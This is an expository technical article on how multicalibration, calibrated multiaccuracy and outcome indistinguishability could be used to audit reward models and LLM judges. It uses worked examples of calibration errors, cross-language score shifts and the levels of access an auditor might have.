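# Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability for auditing reward models and LLM judges

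## Reward models, LLM judges and calibrated scores

Developers of large language models use other models, called evaluators, to grade what their systems write. Two kinds are in wide use. A reward model learns from preferences between responses, collected from people or other AI systems. Given a prompt and a response, it outputs a single number, which is higher for the kind of response that the preferences favored. An LLM judge is a general language model with written instructions to score a response or choose the better of two. Both kinds make mistakes, which tend to cluster on particular types of prompts and responses. Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are guarantees from theoretical computer science that limit such errors on many groups of cases at once. How much they could guarantee about an evaluator depends first on what its scores mean.

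### What evaluators do

Reward models get their name from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. The reward model stands in for the annotators on responses that no person reads. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen et al., 2025) describes two further uses. Developers filter training data by ranking candidate examples by reward and keeping the best ones. In best-of-N sampling, a system can draft several responses to a user's prompt and send only the one with the highest score.

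LLM judges are often used in benchmarks. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, often by an LLM, as increasingly central to how organizations measure and compare AI models. Judges can also replace reward models. In an experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a judge checked responses against yes-or-no criteria that experts had written, about seven per prompt, and the resulting scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge cost only about $12 for 50 training steps.

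The form in which a judge answers matters more than one might expect. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score responses one at a time from 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 distinct values, and two responses to the same prompt tied in about 67% of comparisons. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking directly which response was better cut the ties from 59.8% to 3.9%. It also raised the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge captured, from 21.1% to 61.2%. (The set included 500 easy control pairs, which flatter the totals, but both methods faced the same pairs.)

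### From a choice to a probability

Predicting which of two responses a human will prefer is an ordinary prediction problem. A case X is a prompt and two responses. Its label Y is 1 if a human prefers the first response and 0 if the human prefers the second. A predictor is a function f that assigns each case a probability f(X) that its label is 1. People disagree about responses, and the same person may choose differently on another day, so 0.7 can be the correct probability even though every label is 0 or 1.

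A reward model puts out rewards rather than probabilities, and the usual bridge between them is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give it as the standard formulation. If the two responses earn rewards r₁ and r₂, then

f(X) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Rewards of 2 and 1 give a probability of about 0.73. So do rewards of 5 and 4, because the probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

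One can get a probability from a judge by reading off the probabilities that the model assigns to the words "A" and "B", or by asking it how likely A is to be better. In Landesberg's data, asking came closer to the observed frequencies, with an average gap of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the word probabilities. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, because the order of the responses can sway the verdict.

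The same set-up works for a single response. The label is 1 if a human finds the response acceptable, and the predictor gives the probability that the label is 1.

### Calibration, with an example

A predictor is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives probability v, a fraction v have label 1. If an evaluator is calibrated, people choose the first response in 80% of the comparisons where it gives that response a probability of 0.8.

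Suppose an evaluator makes 200 comparisons and uses only two values.

| Predicted probability | Comparisons | Human chose the first | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps, each weighted by its number of cases. Here it is 0.5 × 0.00 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05. Real evaluators output many different values, so researchers group the predictions into bands, such as ten of width 0.1, and compare each band's average prediction with its share of 1s.

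The Brier score is the average of (f(X) − Y)², the squared distance between prediction and label. It is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 in the first row, 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26 in the second, and 0.21 over all 200 cases. Lower is better for both the Brier score and ECE, but only the Brier score penalizes an evaluator for failing to separate clear cases from doubtful ones. An evaluator that scored every case 0.65 would have an ECE of zero, because people chose the first response in 130 of the 200 cases, but its Brier score would be about 0.23, slightly worse than 0.21. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. For that reason, *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), which measures panels of judges and reward models on four pairwise benchmarks, gives the Brier score and log loss (another proper scoring rule)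 priority over ECE.

The gap in the first row is zero. Suppose that 50 of its 100 comparisons concern code and 50 concern medicine, and that people chose the first response in 48 of the code cases and 32 of the medical ones. The true shares are then 0.96 and 0.64. The evaluator is off by 0.16 in each subject, but in opposite directions, so the errors cancel and the ECE stays at 0.05. Correcting both subjects would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to about 0.20, but there is no way to tell from the original 0.21 alone that this improvement is possible.

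### What average accuracy leaves out

Most published tests of evaluators report accuracy instead of either measure. Accuracy is the share of response pairs that the evaluator ranks in the same order as the reference labels.

An average can hide an evaluator's poor performance on particular groups of cases. If an evaluator is 90% accurate on 98% of cases but no better than chance on the other 2%, its overall accuracy is 89.2%, and few readers would notice the difference. Averages can also hide weaknesses on larger groups. In results that Malik and colleagues published in mid-2025, the best model averaged 84.1% across six domains, but scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and 66.3% at checking precise instructions. Two evaluators further down the table had almost the same average, 80.0% for a reward model from Databricks and 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge. Yet the Databricks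 model scored 74.0% on mathematics and 94.2% on off-topic answers, while Gemini scored 89.8% and 80.5%. The averages give almost no basis for choosing between them. The results also did not split mathematics by language or answer length, so any differences between those groups would remain hidden.

Other summary figures can also mislead. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers and found that raw agreement with reference labels, uncorrected for chance, systematically overstates how well judges discriminate. In Landesberg's main test, on 5,000 prompts, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, mostly because both sets of scores tended to be higher for the same prompts. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

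Accuracy also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, if the rewards for likely responses hardly differ. Adding half a point to every score in one language leaves all comparisons within that language unchanged, but a filter that accepts everything above a fixed score will then let more responses in that language through.

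### The same answers in 23 languages

This is close to what happens in practice. In *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, an ICLR workshop paper, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four prompted judges and four reward models prompts and responses with the same meaning in 23 languages. A language-neutral evaluator should have given them about the same scores in every language.

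Changing only the language shifted scores by up to 0.4 to 0.5 points on the judges' 1-to-5 scale. Hindi, Greek and Hebrew received the highest scores, and Western European languages were near the bottom. Scores were generally higher for languages with less training text available.

Suppose a reward model scores one response 3.2 in French and 3.7 in Hindi, and a better response 3.4 in French and 3.9 in Hindi. It ranks the two correctly in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is perfect, but a filter with a threshold of 3.5 accepts both responses in Hindi and rejects both in French. Among reward models with pairwise accuracy of about 95%, Zhou and colleagues found that the share of responses accepted at a fixed threshold differed by as much as 34 percentage points. If a filter is meant to catch harmful text, such a gap means that users' protection depends on the language they write in.

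The evaluators agreed fairly well on which languages scored higher in one set of difficult chat prompts, where the average correlation between two evaluators was 0.53. Across all the benchmarks it was only about 0.3, and for some pairs it was close to zero. The language effect therefore looks solid, but the particular ranking of languages is less certain. The word "miscalibration" in the title is also looser than the definition above, because the study compares scores with one another and has no human labels for each language. It can show that an evaluator treats Hindi and French differently, but not which of the two it scores wrongly. The comparison also depends on the translations being equally good.

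Results from *MM-Eval* (2024), an earlier benchmark with good and bad responses in many languages, suggest that evaluators may score bad responses in low-resource languages too high while consistently scoring good ones too low. If so, subtracting a fixed amount from every Hindi score would improve the scores of bad responses but make those of good responses less accurate, so the correction has to depend on the score as well as the language.

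Language also affects how far one can trust a model's confidence in its own answers, a problem related to that of trusting an evaluator's scores. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, gave multiple-choice questions to models from eight families. For LLaMA3 the ECE was 4.6% in English and averaged 23.1% in the other languages, a gap that a check in English alone would have missed. Six of the other seven models were also worse calibrated outside English, though for Qwen3 the difference was under two points.

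### Groups, residuals and certificates

Cases can be divided by language or in many other ways. A group is any set of cases defined by a yes-or-no function g of the prompt and responses, with g(X) = 1 for cases in the group. For example, one group could be all cases with a Hindi prompt, and another could be those where the prompt is in Hindi and asks for code, and the first response is longer. Groups usually overlap.

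The residual of a case is Y − f(X), the label minus the predicted probability. A single residual is little use for judging a prediction, because the label is 0 or 1 and the prediction normally lies between them, but the average over a group is informative. A positive average means people choose the first response more often than the evaluator predicts. In the example above, the average residual in the first row was 0.96 − 0.80 = +0.16 for the code comparisons and 0.64 − 0.80 = −0.16 for the medical ones.

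A certificate gives an upper bound on the error for every group in a named family, on a specified distribution of cases and with a specified chance of being wrong. For example, an auditor might certify with 95% confidence that, for comparisons drawn from last month's user traffic, the average residual is within 0.05 of zero on every group in a given list. The certificate would not apply to different traffic or to groups outside the list.

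Existing guarantees for evaluators tend to apply to the population as a whole. The method of Badshah and colleagues lets a judge abstain on doubtful pairs and keeps the error rate among the remaining verdicts below a user-chosen limit, provided that new cases resemble those used to set it up. With a limit of 10%, the observed error rates were just under 10%. This guarantee is useful, but it would still hold if the judge erred on 40% of the verdicts in a subgroup containing a tenth of them, as long as it erred on at most about 6.7% of the rest.

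A separate guarantee for each group would require many labels, because the number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. With 23 languages, six subjects, four ranges of response length and ten families of models that might have written the response, there are more than 9,000 combinations if any attribute can be left unspecified. Estimating one average residual to within about 0.05 takes roughly 400 labeled comparisons, so auditing each combination from scratch would take millions of human judgments. However, a long Hindi answer about code belongs to many of these groups, and a single label for it is evidence about all of them. The overlap also makes corrections harder, because raising the predictions for Hindi answers changes some of the predictions for code too and may make them worse for a group where they were accurate before.

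In 2017 and 2018, computer scientists working on fair risk prediction asked whether a manageable number of labels could support one statement about thousands of overlapping groups. Their groups contained people rather than prompts. They worried that a risk score could be right on average but wrong for some part of the population that nobody had thought to check. One of their answers was multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen family.

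## Multiaccuracy, calibrated multiaccuracy and multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration with the example of a bank that predicts which customers will repay a mortgage. In one community, people are poorer and on average unlikely to repay. A learning algorithm may give everyone there the same low probability, because telling good risks from bad ones is more profitable elsewhere. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, it is calibrated for the community, but it is far too low for the members who could easily repay. An evaluator could make the same mistake by giving every answer in a rare language the average score for that language, and a calibration check on the language as a whole would not detect it.

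Their remedy is to choose a large family of groups in advance, including groups inside other groups, and to require accurate predictions on all of them at once. The three versions of this requirement discussed here differ in what counts as accurate. Multiaccuracy is the weakest and multicalibration the strongest. Both come from the 2017 paper, which later work usually cites by its 2018 conference version. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022) introduced calibrated multiaccuracy, which is stronger than multiaccuracy but weaker than multicalibration.

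### The definitions

G is the family of groups g, and E is an average over the distribution of cases. G normally includes the whole population as a group. The tolerance α is the largest error the guarantee allows. The formulas below follow *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026).

A predictor f is multiaccurate if, for every g in G,

|E[g(X)(Y − f(X))]| ≤ α.

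The product g(X)(Y − f(X)) is the residual for cases in the group and zero for the rest. Multiaccuracy therefore requires the average prediction on each group to be close to the share of its cases with label 1. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that complexity theorists had used the same condition since 2009, calling a simple function indistinguishable from a complicated one if no test in a given family could tell the two apart.

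Calibrated multiaccuracy adds calibration over the whole population:

E|E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ≤ α.

Here E[Y | f(X)] is the share of 1s among cases with a given score, so the left side is the ECE without bands. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) defines a predictor's calibrated multiaccuracy error as the larger of its multiaccuracy error and its ECE.

A predictor is multicalibrated if, for every g in G,

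E|E[g(X)(Y − f(X)) | f(X)]| ≤ α.

To compute the left side, we average g(X)(Y − f(X)) at each score, take the absolute value of each average, and then average these values over the scores. Multiaccuracy combines a group's residuals across all scores before taking the absolute value, so an overestimate at one score can cancel an underestimate at another. Multicalibration prevents this by taking the absolute value at each score first. Every multicalibrated predictor is therefore multiaccurate, and it is also calibrated overall if G includes the whole population.

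### Small groups and the tolerance

All three formulas average over the whole population, so a large error in a small group has little effect on them. For a group g, E[g(X)(Y − f(X))] equals the group's share of the population times the average residual within the group. Suppose an evaluator handles 23 languages equally often, so that each accounts for about 4.3% of cases. It predicts that people will accept every Greek answer, and they accept none. The average error within Greek is 1, the worst possible, but the error in the formula is 0.043. A multiaccuracy certificate with a tolerance of 0.05 would therefore hold for this evaluator. To keep the average error in every language below 0.05, the auditor would need a tolerance of about 0.002.

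Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead average within each group, and they consider only groups that make up at least a share γ of the population. For multiaccuracy, a tolerance of αγ on the average over the whole population guarantees an error of at most α within every such group.

Calibration within a group raises the same difficulty, because some scores will be rare in the group. In one version of their definition, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide the scores into bands of width λ and exempt any band that holds less than a share αλ of the group. If α and λ are both 0.1, there are ten bands, and any band with less than 1% of the group is exempt. The exempt cases make up less than 10% of the group. In each of the other bands, the average error must be at most 0.1.

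Some exemption is unavoidable, because an auditor cannot tell from a handful of labels whether a score of 0.8 is right. But an evaluator could exploit a careless exemption by spreading its predictions over 1,000 different scores, each with 0.1% of the cases. If the auditor compared each score's contribution to the population error with α separately, no contribution could exceed 0.001, so the evaluator would pass at any α of 0.001 or more, however wrong it was. Averaging within each band prevents this, and so does adding up the errors over all scores, as in the multicalibration formula above.

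*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) proposes a way to measure the worst error over subpopulations, and reports that without an adjustment for statistical noise, this figure mostly reflects noise in the smallest ones. Weighting each subpopulation by its expected noise corrects this, but tends to suppress real errors in small subpopulations. A certificate for an evaluator therefore needs to state which average it uses and how small a group it covers, because "multicalibrated within 0.05" could otherwise allow very different amounts of error for Greek.

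### Right on average, wrong in every cell

Suppose a judge predicts whether people will find a response acceptable. Half the prompts are medical and half are not, and in each group the judge scores half the responses 0.6 and the other half 0.8.

| Prompts | Score | Share of all cases | People accept | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.6 | 25% | 80% | +0.2 |
| Medical | 0.8 | 25% | 60% | −0.2 |
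| Other | 0.6 | 25% | 40% | −0.2 |
| Other | 0.8 | 25% | 100% | +0.2 |

People accept 60% of all responses scored 0.6, the average of 80% and 40%, and 80% of those scored 0.8, the average of 60% and 100%, so the judge is perfectly calibrated overall. On medical prompts its average score is 0.7 and people accept 70% of the responses, and the same is true of the other prompts. The judge therefore has calibrated multiaccuracy with zero error for the family made up of medical prompts, other prompts and the whole population. An auditor who plotted calibration over all traffic and then checked the average error on each subject would pass the judge.

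Yet the judge is off by 0.2 in every row. The multicalibration formula gives an error of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1 for medical prompts, or 0.2 if we average only over those prompts.

On medical prompts, people accept higher-scored responses less often than lower-scored ones. A filter that lets through responses scored above 0.7 looks sound overall, because people accept 80% of what it lets through. But on medical prompts, people accept 60% of the responses it lets through and 80% of those it blocks, so picking medical responses at random would work better.

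Replacing each of the judge's scores with the true rate in its row makes the judge multicalibrated and lowers its Brier score from 0.20 to 0.16. Giving every response a score of 0.7 also makes it multicalibrated, since people accept 70% of the responses in both groups, but this raises the Brier score to 0.21. Like ordinary calibration, multicalibration does not show that an evaluator is informative, so a certificate should also report the Brier score. The second repair is avoidable, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that for any predictor there is a multicalibrated one whose squared error is at most slightly higher.

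### Why intersections must be in the family

A judge that scores every response 0.7 can also hide large errors. Suppose that half of all prompts are medical, that half of the answers to each kind of prompt are long, and that people accept responses at the following rates.

| | Long answers | Short answers | All lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Other prompts | 50% | 90% | 70% |
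| All prompts | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The judge uses only one score, so it is multicalibrated on any group where people accept 70% of responses, including "medical", "long answer" and their complements. But it is wrong by 0.2 on all four combinations of topic and length. This pattern is plausible, since readers might want detail on medical questions and brevity elsewhere.

Multicalibration on two groups therefore doesn't guarantee calibration on their intersection, so an auditor who cares about long medical answers has to include that group in the family. The judge's average residual there is +0.2, but the group is a quarter of the population, so the population formula gives 0.05, and a tolerance of 0.05 would still let the judge pass. Adding this intersection also lets the auditor compute the errors on the other three cells by subtraction. The population error on short medical answers is the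 error on all medical answers minus the error on long ones. Each term adds its own tolerance, so with a tolerance of α on each group, the population error can reach 2α on short medical answers and 4α on short answers to other prompts, which take four terms to compute.

With more attributes, multicalibration can miss errors even when the groups combine several of them. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* gives an extreme example. Each case has k yes-or-no attributes, set by independent coin tosses, and the label depends only on whether the number of "yes" attributes is odd or even. A predictor that always gives 1/2 is perfectly multicalibrated on every group that combines fewer than k of the attributes. But the true probability is always 0 or 1, so the predictor is wrong by 1/2 on every case. Human preferences are unlikely to follow such a rule for large k, though interactions between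 two or three attributes seem plausible.

Including every intersection is possible only for short lists of groups. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that n groups can divide the cases into as many as 2^n cells. Ten groups give up to 1,024 cells, and thirty can give more than a billion. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest limiting the family by complexity, for example to all combinations of four attributes or to small decision trees. The more than 9,000 combinations of language, subject, length and model family mentioned earlier already include all their intersections. A certificate for them would rule out errors like the one in the table for those four attributes, but it could still miss an error that depended on something else, such as whether the prompt was a follow-up question.

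### What the scores are good for

Scores with small average errors may still not be useful for decisions. To find out when they are, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, compare the scores with the groups themselves. Any group can serve as a crude decision rule that accepts a response if the case is in the group and rejects it otherwise. The rule's correlation with the labels is the share of cases it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so a coin toss has correlation 0 and a rule with 75% accuracy has correlation 1/2. They ask whether, if some rule in the family does well, a person who sees only the evaluator's scores can do about as well.

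With multiaccuracy alone, the answer can be no, even if a rule in the family is right 75% of the time. Their counterexample can be restated for a judge. Suppose that people accept a response if it has at least two of three qualities, correctness, concision and politeness, and that each quality is present in half of the responses, independently of the others. The family contains every group defined by correctness, concision or both, but none that involves politeness. The judge predicts 1 (accepted) or 0 (rejected) by the same rule as people, but counts rudeness instead of politeness.

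If an answer is both correct and concise, or neither, politeness makes no difference and the judge is right. If it has exactly one of these qualities, politeness decides whether people accept it, and the judge is always wrong. The judge is still perfectly multiaccurate, because half of the answers with exactly one of the qualities are polite, so people accept half of them and the judge accepts the other half, which makes the acceptance rates equal. But people accept exactly half of the answers the judge accepts and half of those it rejects, so its verdicts predict theirs no better than a coin toss. Ignoring the judge and accepting exactly the correct answers would be right 75% of the time. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, the paper shows that similar failures exist for any reasonable family of groups.

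Multiaccuracy starts to help once the best rule has a correlation above 1/2 with the labels. Suppose a rule is right on 90% of cases, which is a correlation of 0.8, and a perfectly multiaccurate judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts. The verdicts must then agree with the rule as often as the labels do. Verdicts and labels each differ from the rule on 10% of cases, so they differ from each other on at most 20%. In general, if the best rule has correlation ρ, the scores have a correlation of at least 2ρ − 1 − 2α with the labels, a bound that guarantees nothing useful when ρ is 1/2 or less.

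Casacuberta and colleagues prove that adding overall calibration removes the restriction. If a predictor is both multiaccurate and calibrated within α, the rule that accepts every case with a score above 1/2 has a correlation of at least ρ − 4α, however small ρ is. Learning theorists call this strong agnostic learning, which means coming close to the best rule in a class without assuming that any rule in it fits the labels well.

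In the proof, calibration ensures that accepting is right 80% of the time when the score is 0.8, and that rejecting is right 70% of the time when the score is 0.3. A calibrated evaluator can therefore be useless only if nearly all its scores are close to 1/2. Multiaccuracy rules this out when some group is correlated with the labels, because the scores must reflect that correlation, and scores that stay near 1/2 cannot. The judge that miscounts politeness is not calibrated. It predicts only 0 and 1, but the true share of positive labels is one half in both cases, so its ECE is 0.5.

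In terms of accuracy, the loss compared with the best rule is at most 2α, or two percentage points for a tolerance of 0.01. (The theorem writes rules as +1 and −1. For groups written as 1 and 0, the multiaccuracy tolerance can triple in the conversion, and the loss can then reach four points.)

The converse does not hold. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* constructs a predictor whose decisions match the best rule in the class but whose average predicted probability is off by at least 0.25. Testing an evaluator's decisions therefore cannot replace testing its probabilities.

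### The case for calibrated multiaccuracy

Casacuberta and colleagues call calibrated multiaccuracy "the Goldilocks zone" because it gives strong agnostic learning with little more computation than multiaccuracy. The algorithms for all three guarantees repeatedly call a weak agnostic learner, a routine that finds some pattern correlated with the labels whenever a strong enough one exists. If the patterns it returns have correlation β with the labels, the number of calls grows as 1/β² for multiaccuracy and calibrated multiaccuracy, and as 1/(α²β⁴) for multicalibration. When α and β are both 0.1, that is about a hundred calls versus a million, ignoring constants. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be smaller. Multicalibration takes extra work because the groups' errors must be small even at scores that few cases receive.

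Calibrated multiaccuracy is also simpler to program than multicalibration. According to *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022), minimizing an ordinary squared or logistic loss over weighted sums of the groups gives multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues alternate between such a regression and a recalibration of the scores. Each step may partly undo the other, but both lower the squared error, so the process must end. Standard software libraries can do both steps, whereas multicalibration needs specialized code. Calibrated multiaccuracy also needs fewer labels, as Lu and colleagues first proved in November 2026, but this saving is smaller than the saving in calls.

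This is a strong case for a single accept-or-reject decision over all traffic, but a weaker one for evaluators whose users care about particular groups. The judge with the backward medical scores has calibrated multiaccuracy, and the theorem's guarantee holds for it. Both of its scores are above 1/2, so it accepts every response and is right 70% of the time, and no rule in its family of groups does better. But the guarantee does not cover someone who filters medical responses at 0.7.

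### What multicalibration adds

For this user, the main benefit of multicalibration is that a score means the same thing in every group. If a multicalibrated judge scores enough medical responses at 0.8, people accept about 80% of them, so one threshold gives similar protection on medical and other prompts. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* lists further properties that follow from multicalibration but not from multiaccuracy alone, including fair rankings of people and confidence intervals that hold for many groups at once. Multicalibration also yields omniprediction, in which one set of scores can be used for many objectives.

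In swap agnostic learning, the predictor is compared with a competitor that may use a different rule from the family at each score. Multicalibration guarantees that no such competitor can do much better than the predictor, but calibrated multiaccuracy does not. Against the judge with the backward medical scores, for example, the competitor would accept only the medical responses among those scored 0.6, and every response scored 0.8. It would be right on 70% of the responses scored 0.6 and 80% of those scored 0.8, or 75% overall, compared with the judge's 70%.

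The remaining advantage of multicalibration concerns errors that no group in the family can explain. Suppose each case has a fixed label, and take all the cases that a multicalibrated evaluator scores 0.8. About a fifth of them have label 0. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan prove that there is a set about twice that size, 40% of the cases at this score, on which no group in the family predicts the labels much better than a coin toss. Roughly speaking, it combines the cases labeled 0 with an equal number labeled 1 that can't be distinguished from them by group membership. Such a set exists at every score that is common enough, and it is largest for scores near 1/2. From calibration and a weighted form of multiaccuracy, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues obtain one such set for the whole population, again of the largest size that can be guaranteed, but not a separate one for each score. To get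 better predictions on these cases, an auditor has to look for attributes outside the family.

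## Outcome indistinguishability and what an auditor may see

A single label is weak evidence about a predicted probability, so multicalibration averages residuals over groups. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, asked instead whether an auditor could tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predicted probabilities. If no auditor of a given kind can, the outcomes give such auditors no grounds for rejecting the predictions. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are two cases of this requirement, and the auditor sees the predicted probabilities only in multicalibration. Giving the auditor still more access makes the guarantee stronger.

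### Real and simulated labels

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the idea with a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patients' files with outcomes attached. The outcomes are either what really happened or random draws from the program's predictions, and the board has to tell which.

For an LLM judge that compares responses, each file is a case X, and the real label Y records a person's choice. The simulated label Ỹ comes from a weighted coin that lands on 1 with probability f(X), so if the judge gives the first response a probability of 0.7, the coin picks it 70% of the time. A distinguisher is a test A that takes a case and a label and outputs 1 or 0. The judge satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if for every A in the class

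|Pr[A(X, Y) = 1] − Pr[A(X, Ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

The left side is the distinguisher's advantage.

Neither of A's outputs counts as a pass. Suppose A outputs 1 when the label favors the longer response, and people choose the longer response in 62% of comparisons. If the judge's simulated labels favor it 75% of the time, A has an advantage of 0.13. A judge that ignored length and favored the longer response 50% of the time would also do badly, with an advantage of 0.12. An indistinguishable judge reproduces people's preferences, including a bias toward longer responses that the developer might rather remove.

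The definition gives the distinguisher one case at a time, but a real auditor has many. Dwork and colleagues show that, for auditors who can query the judge, seeing m cases instead of one multiplies the largest possible advantage by at most m. If that advantage is below 0.001 on one case, it is below 0.05 on fifty.

A judge can satisfy the definition and still be far from the true probabilities on individual cases, like the multicalibrated predictor in the previous section that always gives 1/2 although every true probability is 0 or 1. A stricter definition could require that nobody can tell the judge's probabilities from the true ones. Dwork and colleagues show that when outcomes are nearly deterministic, a single very simple distinguisher of this kind forces the predictions to be close to the true probabilities on average, which is usually unachievable. Auditors also do not have the true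 probabilities to compare with.

An OI certificate also depends on what the auditor knows about each case. If a later auditor has fact-checked the responses, they can use new distinguishers that the old certificate does not cover. The developer can then keep correcting the existing judge with the new information. The number of corrections that remove a sizeable advantage is limited, because each one brings the predictions closer to the truth by at least some minimum amount.

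### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues define four versions of OI, which differ in what the distinguisher sees besides the case and its label. An outside auditor of a proprietary evaluator normally sees only what the developer agrees to share.

An auditor with access to cases only ("no-access OI" in the paper) sees prompts, responses and labels but no scores. The developer, or someone both sides trust, must draw the simulated labels. This arrangement might suit a developer who worries that competitors could use the scores to train a copy of the reward model. The auditor can find out whether the evaluator overrates Hindi answers on average, but not whether it does so at high scores or low ones.

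In sample-access OI, the auditor also sees the score f(X) for each case, as in an exported log of the evaluator's past decisions. The auditor can now draw the simulated labels without help and check calibration within any group.

Under oracle-access OI, the auditor can also query the evaluator on new cases, for example through an API. The most useful queries are often variants of a case in the log. Suppose the log holds 100 comparisons in which a judge gave the first response a probability of 0.7, and people chose it in 70 of them, so the scores look calibrated. The auditor submits each pair again in reverse order. For 50 pairs, the judge still gives 0.7 to the same response, and people chose that response in 45 of them. For the other 50, the judge gives 0.7 to whichever response comes first, and people chose the original first response in only 25. The true shares are 0.9 and 0.5, so the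 judge's 0.7 was too low by 0.2 in the first half and too high by 0.2 in the second. The auditor could not have found this from the log alone unless some other attribute happened to separate the two halves.

In code-access OI, the auditor gets the evaluator's full description, meaning its weights and, for a judge, its instructions. An auditor with enough computing power can run the code, so this level includes query access. It also allows other analysis, such as searching the weights for an internal signal that tracks answer length.

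At every level of access, a finding counts as an advantage only if it helps the auditor distinguish real labels from labels drawn from the model's predictions. An instruction to favor the developer's own products would be worth knowing about, but a judge given that instruction would violate OI only if it made the predicted preferences wrong on the cases being audited.

### From groups to distinguishers

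The link to multicalibration takes one line. Choose a group g and a confidence band B, and let A output 1 if the label is 1, the case is in g and its score is in B. A simulated label is 1 with probability f(X), so

Pr[A = 1 on real labels] − Pr[A = 1 on simulated labels] = E[g(X) · 1{f(X) ∈ B} · (Y − f(X))],

where 1{f(X) ∈ B} is 1 if the score is in the band and 0 otherwise. The right side is the average residual in that group and band, multiplied by their share of all cases. Its absolute value is A's advantage.

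An auditor who sees the scores can detect the error in the previous section's judge, whose medical scores are backward. A quarter of the judge's cases are medical responses scored 0.6, and people accept 80% of them. The combination "medical, scored 0.6, accepted" therefore occurs in 20% of cases with real labels and 15% with simulated ones, an advantage of 0.05. An auditor who cannot see the scores can only count accepted medical responses. These make up 35% of cases with either set of labels, so the advantage is zero.

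Distinguishers can be more complicated than this, but with cases only, each is determined by two groups of cases, those where it outputs 1 if the label is 1 and those where it outputs 1 if the label is 0. For the distinguisher that checks whether the label favors the longer response, these are the comparisons where the first response is longer and those where the second is. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a predictor is multiaccurate within ε/2 on all such groups, no distinguisher in the class has an advantage above ε. Conversely, OI with tolerance αγ guarantees multiaccuracy within α, where γ is the share of cases in the smallest group and errors are averaged within each group. OI with cases only is in this sense equivalent to multiaccuracy, and the groups are about as hard to compute as the distinguishers.

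OI with scores is equivalent to multicalibration in the same sense, but converting from OI to multicalibration can require a very small tolerance. Multicalibration within ε/4 guarantees OI with tolerance ε. In the other direction, when the scores fall into m bands, the theorem requires OI with tolerance α²γ/m to guarantee multicalibration within α. With 23 equally common languages, ten bands and α = 0.1, that tolerance is about 0.00004, compared with about 0.004 for multiaccuracy, because the guarantee also has to cover bands that hold only 1% of the cases in a language.

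### How large an indistinguishable predictor has to be

Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor need not be as complicated as the human preferences it imitates. They measure size as the number of logic gates in a circuit. If every distinguisher has at most s gates, predictors of the following sizes suffice, however complicated the preferences are. The O hides constant factors.

| What the auditor sees | Size that suffices |
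|---|---|
| Cases only | O(s/ε²) |
| Cases with scores | O(s/ε²) |
| Answers to q queries | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| The code | s^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

The proof starts with a predictor that always gives 1/2 and corrects it whenever some distinguisher has an advantage above ε. Each correction lowers the squared distance from the true probabilities by at least 3ε²/4. That distance starts at 1/4 or less, so for ε = 0.1 there can be at most 33 corrections.

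Without queries, each correction adds at most 3s gates, where s is the size of the largest distinguisher, so 33 corrections produce a predictor about a hundred times that size. If distinguishers can make q queries to the predictor, each correction must include a copy of the previous predictor for every query, which can multiply the predictor's size by 2q + 1. With two queries, each correction can make the predictor five times larger, and 33 corrections could increase its size more than 10²³-fold.

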